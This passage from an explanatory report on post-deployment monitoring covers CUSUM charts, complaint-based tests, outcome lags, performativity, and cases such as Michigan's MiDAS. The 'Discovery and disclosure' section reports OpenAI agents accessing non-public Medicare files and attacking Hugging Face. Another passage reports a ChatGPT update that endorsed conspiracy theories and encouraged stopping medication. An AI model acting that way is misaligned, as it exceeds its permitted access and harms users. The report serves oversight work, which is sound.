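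Monitoring every doctor would also have produced many alarms about innocent ones. A team at Imperial College London tried CUSUM charts on 1,009 family doctors, with data from 1993 to 1999. The charts flagged 12, including Shipman. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their figures. At the same rate, charts for the 27,000 or more family doctors in England and Wales would have flagged over 300 for investigation. Death rates among the doctors' patients varied more than 30-fold even after adjustment for age, and the team had to allow for differences between patients that the data didn't show. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend using such charts to choose whom to look at first, and then investigating cautiously.

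England has used the method to monitor hospitals since 2007. CUSUM charts produce monthly alerts on 122 diagnoses and procedures across the country's general hospital trusts, according to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, a paper by the group behind the system. The group says an early alert played a critical part in starting the investigation of Stafford Hospital, where inquiries found severe failings in emergency care.

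### Tests on incident reports

All these charts require a record of every patient's outcome. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) instead tries to find groups that suffer more than their share of harm by using only reports from people who believe a system has harmed them.

The method compares a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who used the system. If a group makes up 5% of loan applicants but 10% of complaints, its ratio is 2. The administrator chooses a worrying ratio, β, and runs a sequential test on every group, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of groups. A high ratio could mean that the group complains more readily. If the group files at most b times as many reports per actual harm as the average, a ratio above β means that its true rate of harm is at least β/b times the average. For example, if b is 1.25,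 a ratio of 1.75 implies a rate of harm at least 40% above average.

Dai and colleagues compared three tests, each with a 10% false-alarm rate. One was a betting test. The other two track a group's share of the reports and raise an alarm when it goes too far above the limit. The finite-sample version guarantees its false-alarm rate at any sample size, while the asymptotic version guarantees it only approximately and needs a minimum number of reports to be reliable.

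Their first trial used real US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. It covered 29 groups by age and sex, with β set to 2. Every test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first. The asymptotic test did so after 34 reports, the betting test after 61 and the finite-sample test after 69, so the alarms would have come between 22 February and 28 March 2021. For boys aged 12 to 17, the betting test was the quickest, at 241 reports, compared with 256 and 530 for the other two. Later research confirmed that young men were most at risk.

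The result is impressive but benefits from hindsight, because the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. They suggest that the case studies of early 2021 could have prompted an administrator to look for it too. Without that prompt, the administrator would have to watch many side effects at once. In the betting test, correcting for a thousand side effects as well as 29 groups would more than double the evidence needed for an alarm.

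The second, harder trial used 2019 data on mortgage applications to three large US lenders, divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age. Harm meant refusing a loan to someone whose debts were low relative to their income. No complaints existed, so the researchers simulated them. The table gives the average number of reports before the first alarm when everyone who was refused a loan complains. Its last column compares the true rate of harm in the first group the betting test flagged with the average rate for all applicants.

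| β | Asymptotic test | Finite-sample test | Betting test | True relative rate, betting test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 69 | 1,546 | 519 | 1.65 |
| 1.4 | 163 | 3,214 | 1,073 | 1.72 |
| 1.6 | 586 | 7,410 | 2,714 | 1.75 |
| 1.8 | 2,703 | 29,751 | 9,977 | 1.89 |

At a β of 1.8, the finite-sample test raised no alarm within 40,000 reports in 24 of the 100 runs. The delays grow so fast because raising β narrows the gap between it and a group's actual ratio, and the data needed grow roughly with the inverse square of that gap. Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a small β and raising it, which is statistically valid with these tests. They favour the betting test. It is slower than the asymptotic test, but its guarantee holds at any sample size, and the groups it flagged were on average more severely affected.

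The speed of detection also depends on who complains. With β at 1.2, the betting test needed 638 reports to raise an alarm when financially healthy applicants were the most likely to complain about a refusal, and 403 when they were the least likely. The evidence was worse in the faster case, because most of the complaints were about refusals that didn't count as harm in the trial.

The flagged groups did have high rates of harm, but the mathematics didn't guarantee it. When everyone complained, one group's reports per actual harm were 2.3 times the average. For that group, even a ratio of 1.8 would show only that its rate of harm was at least 0.78 times the average, which is no evidence of unfair treatment. In real use nobody would know that 2.3 figure, and a campaign that encouraged one group to complain could trigger an alarm by itself.

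The method also can't detect a fault that harms every group equally, because the groups' shares of the reports stay the same. The triage hospital would still need its CUSUM to detect the 1.25 fault, and could use reports to look for groups nobody thought to monitor.

Few AI systems have a reporting scheme like the one for vaccines. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) say they know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use, and find that existing AI incident databases mostly collect news events, which can't be turned into evidence about one system's behaviour. They also describe a case in which informal complaints worked. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users posted examples of it endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the update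 about a week later. That fault affected users of every kind and made for funny or shocking posts. An AI medical note-taking tool that made mistakes only with drugs taken on a schedule would be much less likely to attract the same attention.

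## Adding up the delay from harm to action

The time a monitoring chart takes to turn recorded outcomes into an alarm is only part of the delay. Before the chart can count a harm, the harm has to become visible and someone has to record it. The faulty model keeps ranking patients until someone has investigated the alarm and then repaired the model or switched it off.

### From a faulty decision to a repair

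The table divides this time into eight stages.

| Stage | Who controls it | What typically lengthens it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The hospital, through how many patients the model ranks | Few patients, or a fault that affects only unusual cases |
| Harm | Largely nobody, since it depends on the illness | Slow diseases |
| Visible outcome | Whoever follows patients up | Long follow-up periods, patients who never return |
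| Record | The staff who enter outcomes and the organisations that hold them | Backlogs, records split between hospitals |
| Attribution to the system | The hospital, with the developer's logs | Other plausible causes, no note of which model version ranked the patient |
| Enough cases for an alarm | Whoever sets the false-alarm rate and the power | Small faults, small groups, strict thresholds |
| Review | The hospital's managers, sometimes a regulator | Earlier false alarms, disputes about the baseline |
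| Action | The developer for a repair, the hospital for switching off | Testing of the repair, no other way to triage patients |

The stages can overlap or change order. For example, the hospital must link each outcome to a decision before counting it, but it usually learns only in the review whether the model caused the excess. In the running example, the 90-day outcome lag covers the harm, the visible outcome and the record.

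No single organisation controls the whole sequence. A hospital can hire people to clear a backlog of records, but it can't shorten the time a disease takes to progress, and it may have to wait months for a developer to fix the system.

If nobody counts outcomes, people have to discover faults some other way. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, calls a failure silent if people discover it only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, weeks to months later. By that definition, 53% of 36 publicly documented incidents were silent. The true share could be higher because the sample can't include undiscovered failures, but one researcher chose the incidents, so they are weak evidence either way.

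### What the outcome lag costs

The total number of excess harms follows from how long the faulty model runs. Suppose the test needs n decisions, the model makes v decisions a day, and the outcome lag is L days. Collecting the decisions takes n/v days, and the last outcome arrives L days later, so the alarm comes n/v + L days after the fault begins. In that time the model makes n + vL decisions. If the fault adds e to the rate of harm, then

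excess harms by the alarm = n × e + v × L × e

The first term, the statistical toll, is the number of excess harms among the decisions that the test uses. The second is decision volume × outcome lag × excess harm rate.

For the 1.25 fault, 26 people are harmed during the statistical delay. The lag adds 137 × 90 × 0.005, or about 62 more people. The alarm comes on day 128, by which time the fault has harmed about 88 people.

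On day 128 the hospital has outcomes only for patients triaged in the first 38 days, so its records show about 26 excess harms. The other 62 are among patients whose outcomes haven't arrived. Switching the model off that day won't undo their triage, so the hospital will keep finding these harms for another three months.

(The formula assumes that every outcome arrives after exactly 90 days. Many deaths would be known sooner, but a hospital that counts them early must allow for the patients whose follow-up is incomplete, or its recent results will look better than they are.)

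Higher volume raises only the second term. A hospital chain with ten times as many patients would get its alarm on day 94, more than a month earlier, but by then the fault would have harmed about 640 people. The lag accounts for more of the harm than the test does whenever the model makes more than n decisions during the lag. For the 1.25 fault, the threshold is 58 decisions a day, and most widely used AI systems make far more.

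The lag also changes which faults do the most damage. This table uses the hospital's own volume and the same four faults as before.

| Relative rate | Day of the alarm | Statistical toll | Excess harms from the lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 318 | 63 | 25 | 87 |
| 1.25 | 128 | 26 | 62 | 88 |
| 1.5 | 100 | 14 | 123 | 137 |
| 2 | 93 | 8 | 247 | 254 |

(Some totals differ by one because of rounding.) Without a lag, the smallest fault harms the most people before the test. With a 90-day lag, the largest fault harms almost three times as many as the smallest. Three days of decisions are enough to detect a doubling of the harm rate, but the hospital can't use them until day 93.

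Better statistics help little here. The CUSUM with one false alarm a year needed 4,220 decisions and 21 excess harms to raise an alarm. With the lag added, the alarm comes on about day 121, after 83 excess harms, which saves five people out of 88. Even a hypothetical test that needed only one outcome would not prevent the 62 excess harms that occur during the lag.

### How long outcomes take elsewhere

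Ninety days is a short delay for many uses of AI. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) collects figures from earlier research on how long outcomes take to become known. Banks learn of card fraud after days or weeks, when customers report payments they didn't make. Insurance claims take months to years, and so do clinical outcomes, depending on the disease.

Loan defaults take longer to appear than card fraud, partly because of how banks define default. Under the international Basel rules, a borrower is generally in default once a payment is more than 90 days late. If the first instalment is due after a month, a borrower who never pays still takes about four months to default. Most defaulters pay for a while first, so they take longer. The Basel rules also ask banks to estimate the chance of default over a year, so a bank must wait at least a year to compare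 that estimate with what happened.

Reoffending takes even longer to measure. For its standard measure in England and Wales, the Ministry of Justice follows offenders for one year, then allows another six months for courts to deal with any offences. A tool's predictions of reoffending therefore can't be checked against this measure until 18 months after a prisoner's release.

At the hospital's volume and excess rate, a two-week lag would add about 10 excess harms, a four-month lag 83 and an 18-month lag 375. With the 18-month lag, the 26 excess harms from the statistical delay are a fifteenth of the total.

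### Review and repair

An alarm may be false, so the hospital will probably investigate before it changes anything. If the review takes 30 days and the model stays in use, the 1.25 fault harms another 21 people, bringing the total to about 108 by day 158. If the repair takes two more weeks, the fault harms about 10 more.

Solozobov notes that regulated financial institutions must put software changes through strict quality checks and manual validation. These requirements, combined with outcomes that arrive late, can stretch the time between suspecting a problem and confirming it to six months or more.

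The hospital could instead switch the model off during the review, but then a false alarm deprives patients of a working model. Suppose triage without the model would harm 2.2% of patients. Switching the model off for 30 days then prevents about 12 excess harms if the fault is real and causes about 8 if the alarm is false. Switching it off is therefore better if the fault is more than 40% likely to be real.

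That threshold isn't hard to reach. If the hospital put the chance of the 1.25 fault at 10% beforehand, an alarm from a test with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate raises it to 64%. The hospital can do this calculation before any alarm, so the decision to switch off needn't wait for a meeting.

### Simulations of late outcomes

In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) tested how an outcome lag delays an alarm. They trained a model on a mental health survey of technology workers to predict which respondents had sought treatment. They then built a "digital twin", a statistical copy of the relationships in the survey that generates artificial respondents. In 20 steps, they reduced the link between symptoms that interfere with work and seeking treatment to half its strength. The model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, fell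 from 78% to 69%.

Their detector raised an alarm when precision fell more than five percentage points below its starting value. They assumed 300 respondents a day, so the 20 steps represented about 33 days. With instant outcomes, the first alarm came at step 6, on about day 10. With a one-week lag, it came at step 10, on about day 17. With a lag of a month or a year, the detector never raised an alarm.

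"Never" means only that the simulation was too short. A one-month lag is 18 steps, so at step 20 the detector had outcomes only up to step 2, when almost nothing had changed. If the simulation had continued, the alarm would have come on at about day 40 (the original 10 days plus the 30-day lag), or about day 375 with a one-year lag. The experiment confirms that the full lag is added to the detection time.

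The detection times also depend partly on chance. Each step included about 265 positive predictions, so chance alone would produce a five-point drop roughly one time in twelve. The drop was ten points at step 6 but under five at each of the next three steps. A detector with a proper limit on false alarms might well have needed longer, even if outcomes had been known instantly.

Solozobov studied what a bank can still know during the *blind period*, his term for the wait for outcomes. He used 590,540 online card transactions over 182 days, 3.5% of them fraudulent. He trained a simple model on the first month and used it to score the rest. He then made artificial changes to five later 30-day windows and checked three kinds of proxy that don't need outcomes: shifts in the model's scores, shifts in its inputs, and changes in its uncertainty.

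The proxies revealed the change in all five windows when the inputs changed, but in none when only the outcomes changed. To change only the outcomes, Solozobov left the transactions alone and relabelled more and more of the frauds as legitimate, until the recorded fraud rate was 0.2%. The proxies gave exactly the same readings as with the original labels.

The zero follows from the design, because proxies that use only transactions and scores can't react to a label. It still matters, since a bank whose customers behave differently after approval could face the same problem. The five out of five came from an easy test, because the artificial noise moved the inputs far beyond the limit Solozobov had set for an alarm. He tested only three of the seven kinds of proxy he describes, on one dataset.

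He also combined four measures into a score for how well the available evidence supports a decision to keep using the model. One of them is the age of the latest confirmed outcomes. Even with no change in the transactions, the score fell below his minimum of 0.5 after about 32 days. But he chose a rate that halves the value of old outcomes about every 35 days, and his simple model started close to the minimum. The 32 days depend on these choices, so they shouldn't be used as a deadline for other systems.

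### Michigan's false fraud findings

An automated system called MiDAS made tens of thousands of false accusations of unemployment benefit fraud in Michigan, although a very small test could have exposed the problem. The state's unemployment agency began using it on 1 October 2013, according to the local news service Gongwer. Under the law at the time, people who appeared to have obtained benefits by fraud had to repay them with interest, plus a penalty of four times the amount. The agency stopped letting the computer decide cases in August 2015, after 22 months.

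The fullest count of false fraud findings is in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer made alone, and 44% of another 22,589 in which an investigator took part after the computer started the case. Altogether, about 44,000 findings were false.

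The higher figure of 93% in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) comes from an earlier, smaller check. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), the agency had by then found no fraud in 20,965 of the 22,427 cases it had reviewed.

People could still owe money after a reversal. The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. Its interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), breaks down the reversals in cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, which could make someone seem to have worked during weeks of unemployment. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this method. In another 7.5%,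 the relevant information had arrived after the decision, and nobody had revisited the case.

The agency needed very little data to detect an error rate of 85%. Suppose it would have tolerated errors in 10% of the computer's findings. It could have properly investigated five findings chosen at random and raised an alarm if three or more were wrong. That test has a false-alarm rate below 1% and 97% power. The computer made about 60 findings a day, so the agency had enough findings to run the test within hours of starting the system. Each month the system kept running added about 1,550 false findings by the computer alone.

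Gongwer says there has never been a public airing of who knew what and when. But the agency probably didn't check a sample of findings regularly, because an error rate this high could hardly have lasted 22 months if it had. Without such checks, the agency couldn't have seen the problem in its records, because a wrongly accused person who didn't appeal left the same record as a guilty one. Appeals resolved 4,955 cases from the period, but in the 62,784 cases the agency later reviewed, people had accepted or ignored the penalty.

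Michigan Public reports that the fund for penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. This could have been a warning, but an agency that trusts its system could easily misread the increase as proof that it is catching more fraud.

Stopping the system didn't undo the harm. The state had taken people's wages and tax refunds. According to Michigan Public (2017), it dropped criminal charges against 186 people only in July 2017. The agency finished its review that August and began refunding $20.8 million, but it still opposed paying damages. Michigan Public reports that a $20 million settlement followed in October 2022, seven years after the automatic decisions ended.

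### Discovery and disclosure

If an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) opens files without permission, one case is enough to raise an alarm. The delay then comes from noticing the event, tracing it to the agent and telling those affected.

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was researching public medical spending gained access to non-public files on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post based on OpenAI's account and on press reports, gives the later dates:

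- **Mid-August:** OpenAI finds the access while reviewing its agents' earlier activity.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible.
- **11 September:** The agency reads the email.
- **15 September:** The agency informs the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security.
- **22 September:** The agency contacts OpenAI for details.

It took about eight weeks to discover the breach, and OpenAI took nearly four more to disclose it by email, 84 days in all. Australia's own systems had also missed the breach. After the email, the Australian side took another 12 days to ask OpenAI for details.

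OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no sign of a wider compromise of the network. He criticised the company's delay and announced an investigation, which will also examine why the government's systems didn't detect the breach.

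In another breach, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report. Asianet Newsable dates OpenAI's public disclosure to late July. Attribution took a week from the end of the attack, compared with about eight weeks for the Medicare portal.

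In the Hugging Face case, the victim had already reported an attack, so OpenAI had a known event to explain. Nobody had reported anything in Australia, and OpenAI found the Medicare access only because the July attack led it to review older activity.

Faster disclosure would have shortened only part of the Australian delay. If OpenAI had written to the government on the day it discovered the access, the delay would have been about 58 days instead of 84. Legal reporting deadlines also do little to shorten the time before discovery, since they usually start when a company learns of an incident. To shorten the first eight weeks, OpenAI would have had to check its agents' activity sooner, or Services Australia would have had to check its own portal sooner.

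According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it wanted to complete its investigation before giving a detailed account. It now says it should have shared preliminary findings earlier. An early warning would have been less certain, but Services Australia could have started searching its own records in August.

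## When the recorded outcomes mislead

Waiting for more outcomes reduces random error but not bias. If the records misrepresent how the model performs, collecting more of them only makes the hospital more confident in a wrong answer. This can happen when doctors act on the predictions, when a system refuses people whose outcomes then never occur, or when staff don't report harms.

### Warnings that prevent the harm they predict

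*Performativity* is the effect a prediction has on the outcome it predicts when people act on it. For example, TREWS is an early-warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It estimates a patient's chance of septic shock under standard care alone. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that TREWS reduced deaths in hospital by making high-risk patients more likely to get antibiotics. But when the antibiotics prevent septic shock, a correct warning looks like a false one.

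Suppose a system like this flags 1,000 of 10,000 patients. Under standard care, 40% of the flagged patients and 2% of the others would go into septic shock. If doctors treat all the flagged patients and halve their risk, 200 patients avoid septic shock, but the share of warnings that come true falls from 40% to 20%. The model's *AUC* also falls, from 0.81 to 0.72. (AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk score to a random patient who goes into shock than to a random one who doesn't, counting ties as half.) A hospital that monitored only accuracy might withdraw a model that was saving lives.

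A simple count of harms doesn't have this problem, because prevented harms lower the count. But the problem returns if the triage hospital uses the model's own predictions to adjust its CUSUM chart for how ill the patients are. Suppose the model correctly predicts that 3% of patients would be harmed under standard care, and the extra attention it prompts lowers this to 2%. A fault that raises the rate to 2.5% still leaves it below the chart's 3% baseline. The chart is then unlikely to raise an alarm, however long the fault lasts.

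One sign of performativity is a drop in accuracy soon after launch, mainly among patients with high predicted risks, while the overall harm rate stays level or falls. A hospital can also test for it directly by intervening on a set number of cases, as *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes. The test gives a yes-or-no answer on whether predictions are changing outcomes. The hospital can repeat it, since doctors' reliance on a model may change.

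### Why untreated patients can mislead

Judging the model only on patients who received standard care avoids outcomes changed by extra treatment, but it leaves mostly patients with low predicted risks. If doctors give extra treatment to 900 of the 1,000 flagged patients in the sepsis example, only 100 of the remaining 9,100 patients are flagged.

Suppose the model deteriorates, so that only 20% of flagged patients, instead of 40%, would go into shock without treatment. Its true error rate under standard care, counting both false warnings and missed cases, rises from 7.8% to 9.8%, but its error rate among the untreated patients rises only from 2.6% to 2.9%. The model can also appear to improve just because doctors trust it more. If they had treated only half of the flagged patients the year before, the error rate among the untreated would have been 5.1%, and it would have fallen to 2.6% without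 any change in the model.

Feng and colleagues' solution is to compare patients with the same predicted risk. Of the 100 flagged patients who went untreated, about 40 should go into shock if the model is right, and only about 20 will if it has deteriorated. That difference is easy to detect. The comparison is valid under either of two assumptions:

- **Conditional exchangeability:** among patients with the same prediction and the same recorded characteristics, doctors' treatment choices are unrelated to how the patients would do without treatment.
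- **Constant selection bias:** doctors do use information that the records lack, but the resulting bias stays the same over time.

If doctors don't treat flagged patients who look well, perhaps only 25% of those patients will go into shock, and a correct prediction of 40% will look wrong. This violates the first assumption. The hospital can still use 25% as a baseline and monitor for changes, provided that doctors keep choosing whom to treat in the same way. A new head of department or treatment guideline could change how they choose.

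Feng and colleagues also simulated three levels of doctors' trust in a model whose predictions had deteriorated most for high-risk patients. Detection generally took longer as trust rose, because doctors left fewer of those patients untreated. An alternative method, which gives extra weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones, never detected the deterioration at the highest level of trust, even though the researchers gave it the true treatment probabilities.

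They then tried their method on records from 2,434 surgical patients, with a model that predicted nausea and vomiting after anaesthesia. The method raised an alarm in late 2020. The hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the virus itself may have harmed some patients' health. They couldn't tell from the alarm which of these had caused it.

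### Six ways to monitor a readmission model

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a hypothetical model that predicts whether a patient will need to return to hospital within 30 days. After seeing the prediction, the doctor decides whether to book a follow-up appointment. The researchers compared six monitoring methods, all variants of the CUSUM chart, which combine three alarm criteria with two sources of data. The data come either from patients whose doctors chose who got an appointment or from patients given appointments by a lottery weighted towards the model's recommendation.

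| Reason for an alarm | Requirements with a lottery | Requirements when doctors choose |
|---|---|---|
| Too few predictions come true overall | Every patient has some chance of each option | The same, plus conditional exchangeability and a preliminary study of doctors' choices |
| Too few predictions come true in a particular group | As above, plus groups and limits set in advance | As above, plus groups and limits set in advance |
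| Predicted risks are too extreme in some group | Groups and a tolerance set in advance | The same, plus conditional exchangeability |

The first two criteria rely on weighting. If a patient had only a 5% chance of going without an appointment and did go without one, that patient's result counts 20 times, to stand in for similar patients who got one. Weighting fails if some kinds of patient always get an appointment, because no similar patient went without one to stand in for them. This failure is more likely with a more accurate model, because doctors have more reason to follow it.

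In the simulations, a fault began at the 500th patient and moved true risks 10 or 20 percentage points towards the middle, making the model's predictions overconfident. The fault affected either patients with an appointment or those without, and either everyone in that category or only one group. The researchers set each method's false-alarm rate at 10% over 4,000 patients and included a naive method that took the recorded outcomes at face value.

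The naive method was the fastest when the fault affected everyone, but among the slowest in some other cases. It was fast partly because the share of high-risk predictions that came true had already dropped when doctors began acting on the model, which left the method close to an alarm before anything went wrong. Of the methods that corrected for treatment, those that tested for overconfident predictions consistently had the most power, and their advantage was biggest when the fault was small or affected few patients. The results appear as curves of alarms over time, without average delays, so they rank the methods by speed but don't show how many patients each one typically needed to detect a fault.

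That ranking deserves somewhat less weight because the simulated fault was overconfidence, which is what the top-ranked criterion tests for. The criterion can also raise an alarm when nothing has changed, if the model was badly calibrated from the start.

The lottery did not consistently speed up detection. It did so when the fault affected patients with an appointment, because it gave more patients appointments, but it slowed detection when the fault affected those without one. With the overconfidence criterion, the lottery made little difference. Feng and colleagues therefore consider it reasonable to use that criterion without a lottery, when doctors choose as they ordinarily would. In the simulation, however, conditional exchangeability held by design because doctors' choices depended only on the model's predictions, whereas real doctors also look at the patient.

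### Harmful predictions that come true

When a treatment is scarce or has serious side effects, doctors sometimes reserve it for patients who are likely to do well. A prediction that a patient will do badly can then come true because it led the doctor to withhold treatment. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can harm patients in this way while its AUC stays the same or rises.

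One example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner, so a model trained on past patients correctly predicts shorter survival for people who have them. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital stops giving these patients radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the hospital is now treating the wrong patients.

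The following numbers are invented. There are 1,000 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy makes no difference to those with slow-growing tumours.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survivors, slow-growing tumours | 600 | 600 |
| Six-month survivors, fast-growing tumours | 400 | 200 |
| Total deaths within six months | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

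The new policy kills 200 people within six months, and the model's AUC improves because the gap between the two groups has widened. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' numerical experiments, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects.

A hospital will notice the 200 extra deaths if it compares deaths with the rate before it introduced the model, but not if it uses the model's first year as the baseline, because that year already includes the harm. Retraining can also hide the harm, because a model retrained on the new records will correctly predict 20% survival for untreated patients with fast-growing tumours.

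Before retraining, the harm is visible in the model's *calibration*, or how well predicted risks match actual rates. The original model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model stays perfectly calibrated after launch, it has either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. Good calibration across all patients is therefore no evidence that a model helps them. The advice to check calibration among untreated patients still holds, because that check tests whether the predictions are still right for a fixed treatment.

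Bad calibration doesn't prove harm either, since the successful sepsis warnings also made calibration worse. The policy is probably harming patients if they do worse than predicted after the hospital withdraws their treatment, and probably helping them if they do better than predicted after extra treatment. Both conclusions assume that nothing else, such as the mix of patients or another treatment, changed at the same time.

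To avoid relying on that assumption, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a *cluster randomised trial*, which gives some randomly chosen doctors or other caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. Randomising doctors instead of patients also keeps a doctor from applying what they learned from the model to patients in the comparison group. However, it lowers power, because the design effect applies to patients who share a doctor.

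### Holdouts and the objection to them

In a *randomised holdout*, a small random share of patients receives standard care whatever the model predicts. The model still scores them, but doctors don't see the scores. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on performativity, describes holdouts as a way to get unbiased data once a model influences outcomes, but notes that they are hard to use for models that predict readmission or death.

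A small holdout can be enough when the outcome is frequent. In the sepsis example, about 61 flagged patients without a visible warning would be enough to distinguish a true risk of 25% from the predicted 40%, with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. Holdouts have much less power when the outcome is rare. Suppose the triage hospital holds out 5% of its patients, or 2,500 a year, and triage without the model harms 2.2% of them. If a fault raises the harm rate among the other patients to 2.5%, a year of data gives only 26% power to detect that they are harmed more often than the holdout. Even if the hospital held out half of its patients, the power would be only 72%.

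The ethical objection is that a hospital would deliberately withhold a warning that could save someone's life, a choice that would be hard to explain to the patient's family. If the model works and antibiotics halve the risk, withholding the warnings will cause about 12 extra cases of septic shock among those 61 patients.

The usual defence of a holdout is that nobody knows at first whether the model helps. Patients in the holdout get the care that everyone received before the model arrived, and in the radiotherapy example that care was better. If the triage model is faulty, the 2,500 patients in the holdout would suffer about 7 or 8 fewer harms a year than they would under the model. If it works, they would suffer about 5 more. A hospital that is unwilling to withhold the model from a few patients has no comparison, and could go on using a harmful model without finding out.

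This reply is convincing for a new model, but less so as evidence of the model's benefit accumulates. Once good trials show that sepsis warnings save lives, it is hard to justify withholding them from high-risk patients just to check calibration. The hospital could then limit the holdout to patients near the treatment threshold, for whom the decision could reasonably go either way, and let doctors override it. The hospital should also decide in advance what result would end the holdout.

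A hospital can sometimes measure the effect of its treatment policy without withholding treatment from any more patients. If it treats everyone with a predicted risk above 30%, patients at 29% and 31% are nearly alike except for their treatment, so a jump in outcomes at the threshold measures the effect. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) develops this method, known as *regression discontinuity*, for models that the hospital keeps updating. Updates complicate the analysis because one patient's outcome can affect how the hospital treats later patients.

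The method assumes that nobody adjusts the model's inputs to move a patient across the threshold. It measures the effect of assigning treatment, which differs from the effect of receiving it if some doctors ignore the model. The result applies mainly to patients near the threshold, so it gives little information about those at 80%.

### Refused borrowers and detained defendants

An untreated patient still has an outcome, but a rejected borrower can't default on the loan, and a detained defendant can't reoffend in the community. The records therefore show which of the bank's approvals and the court's releases were wrong, but not which refusals and detentions were wrong. Medicine has a version of this problem called *verification bias*. Feng and colleagues explain that the result of a diagnostic test can determine who gets the biopsy that would show whether the test was right.

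Suppose a bank has 10,000 applicants. Its model approves 8,000, of whom 5% default, and refuses 2,000, of whom 20% would have defaulted. A fault then makes the model refuse another 1,000 applicants who are as reliable as those it approves. The default rate among approved borrowers stays at 5%. If the fault instead made the model refuse the riskier applicants among those it used to approve, the default rate would fall, and the bank might mistake the fault for an improvement.

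The refusal rate rises immediately from 20% to 30%, so the bank can see that something has changed, but not whether the model has become too strict or the applicants have become riskier. To find out which, it can approve a random sample of the applicants whom the model refused. The fault lowers the true default rate among refused applicants from 20% to 15%, because a third of them are now good borrowers. Detecting that drop with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate takes about 370 loans. If the model is working, about 74 of them will default. The bank must also wait long enough for defaults to appear.

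These random approvals are a holdout in reverse and are easier to defend, because the applicant gets what they asked for. The bank pays most of the cost, although a loan that someone can't repay harms the borrower too. The bank can keep the loans small, exclude the riskiest applicants and apply its conclusions only to those who remain.

Few courts would release a random sample of defendants they consider dangerous, but courts can have people review a random sample of detention decisions without seeing what the model recommended. Reviewers may find a wrong criminal record or a misread file, but they can't learn whether the defendant would have reoffended. A loan officer who rereads refused applications can likewise find errors, but can't learn whether the applicants would have repaid. Review works best where the file is enough to show whether the decision was correct, as with many of Michigan's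 false fraud findings.

Another option is to compare judges. Suppose cases are assigned to judges at random, and a strict and a lenient judge each hear 10,000. The strict judge releases 7,000 defendants, of whom 1,400 reoffend. The lenient judge releases 8,000, of whom 1,500 reoffend. The extra 1,000 releases lead to 100 extra reoffenders, so about 10% of the people whom only the lenient judge would release reoffend. That is half the 20% rate among those the strict judge releases, which suggests that the strict judge is detaining the wrong people.

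This calculation assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge releases, plus some others. It also needs a lot of data. Even with 20,000 defendants, the 95% confidence interval for the 10% estimate runs from about 0% to 20%. The comparison provides no information about defendants whom both judges would detain.

### Harms that nobody reports

If staff at the triage hospital record only one serious harm in ten, the recorded baseline is 0.2% instead of 2%. Detecting a fault that multiplies the harm rate by 1.25 then takes about 53,400 decisions, or 13 months, plus the outcome lag. Over those decisions, the fault causes about 260 extra serious harms, of which staff record about 26.

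That calculation assumes that staff always record the same share of harms. If the fault raises the harm rate by a quarter while busy staff go from recording 10% of harms to recording 8%, the recorded rate stays at 0.2%, and no amount of data will reveal the fault. If a training course raises the share from 10% to 12.5%, the recorded rate rises by a quarter, as it would under the fault with constant recording, although nothing is wrong with the model.

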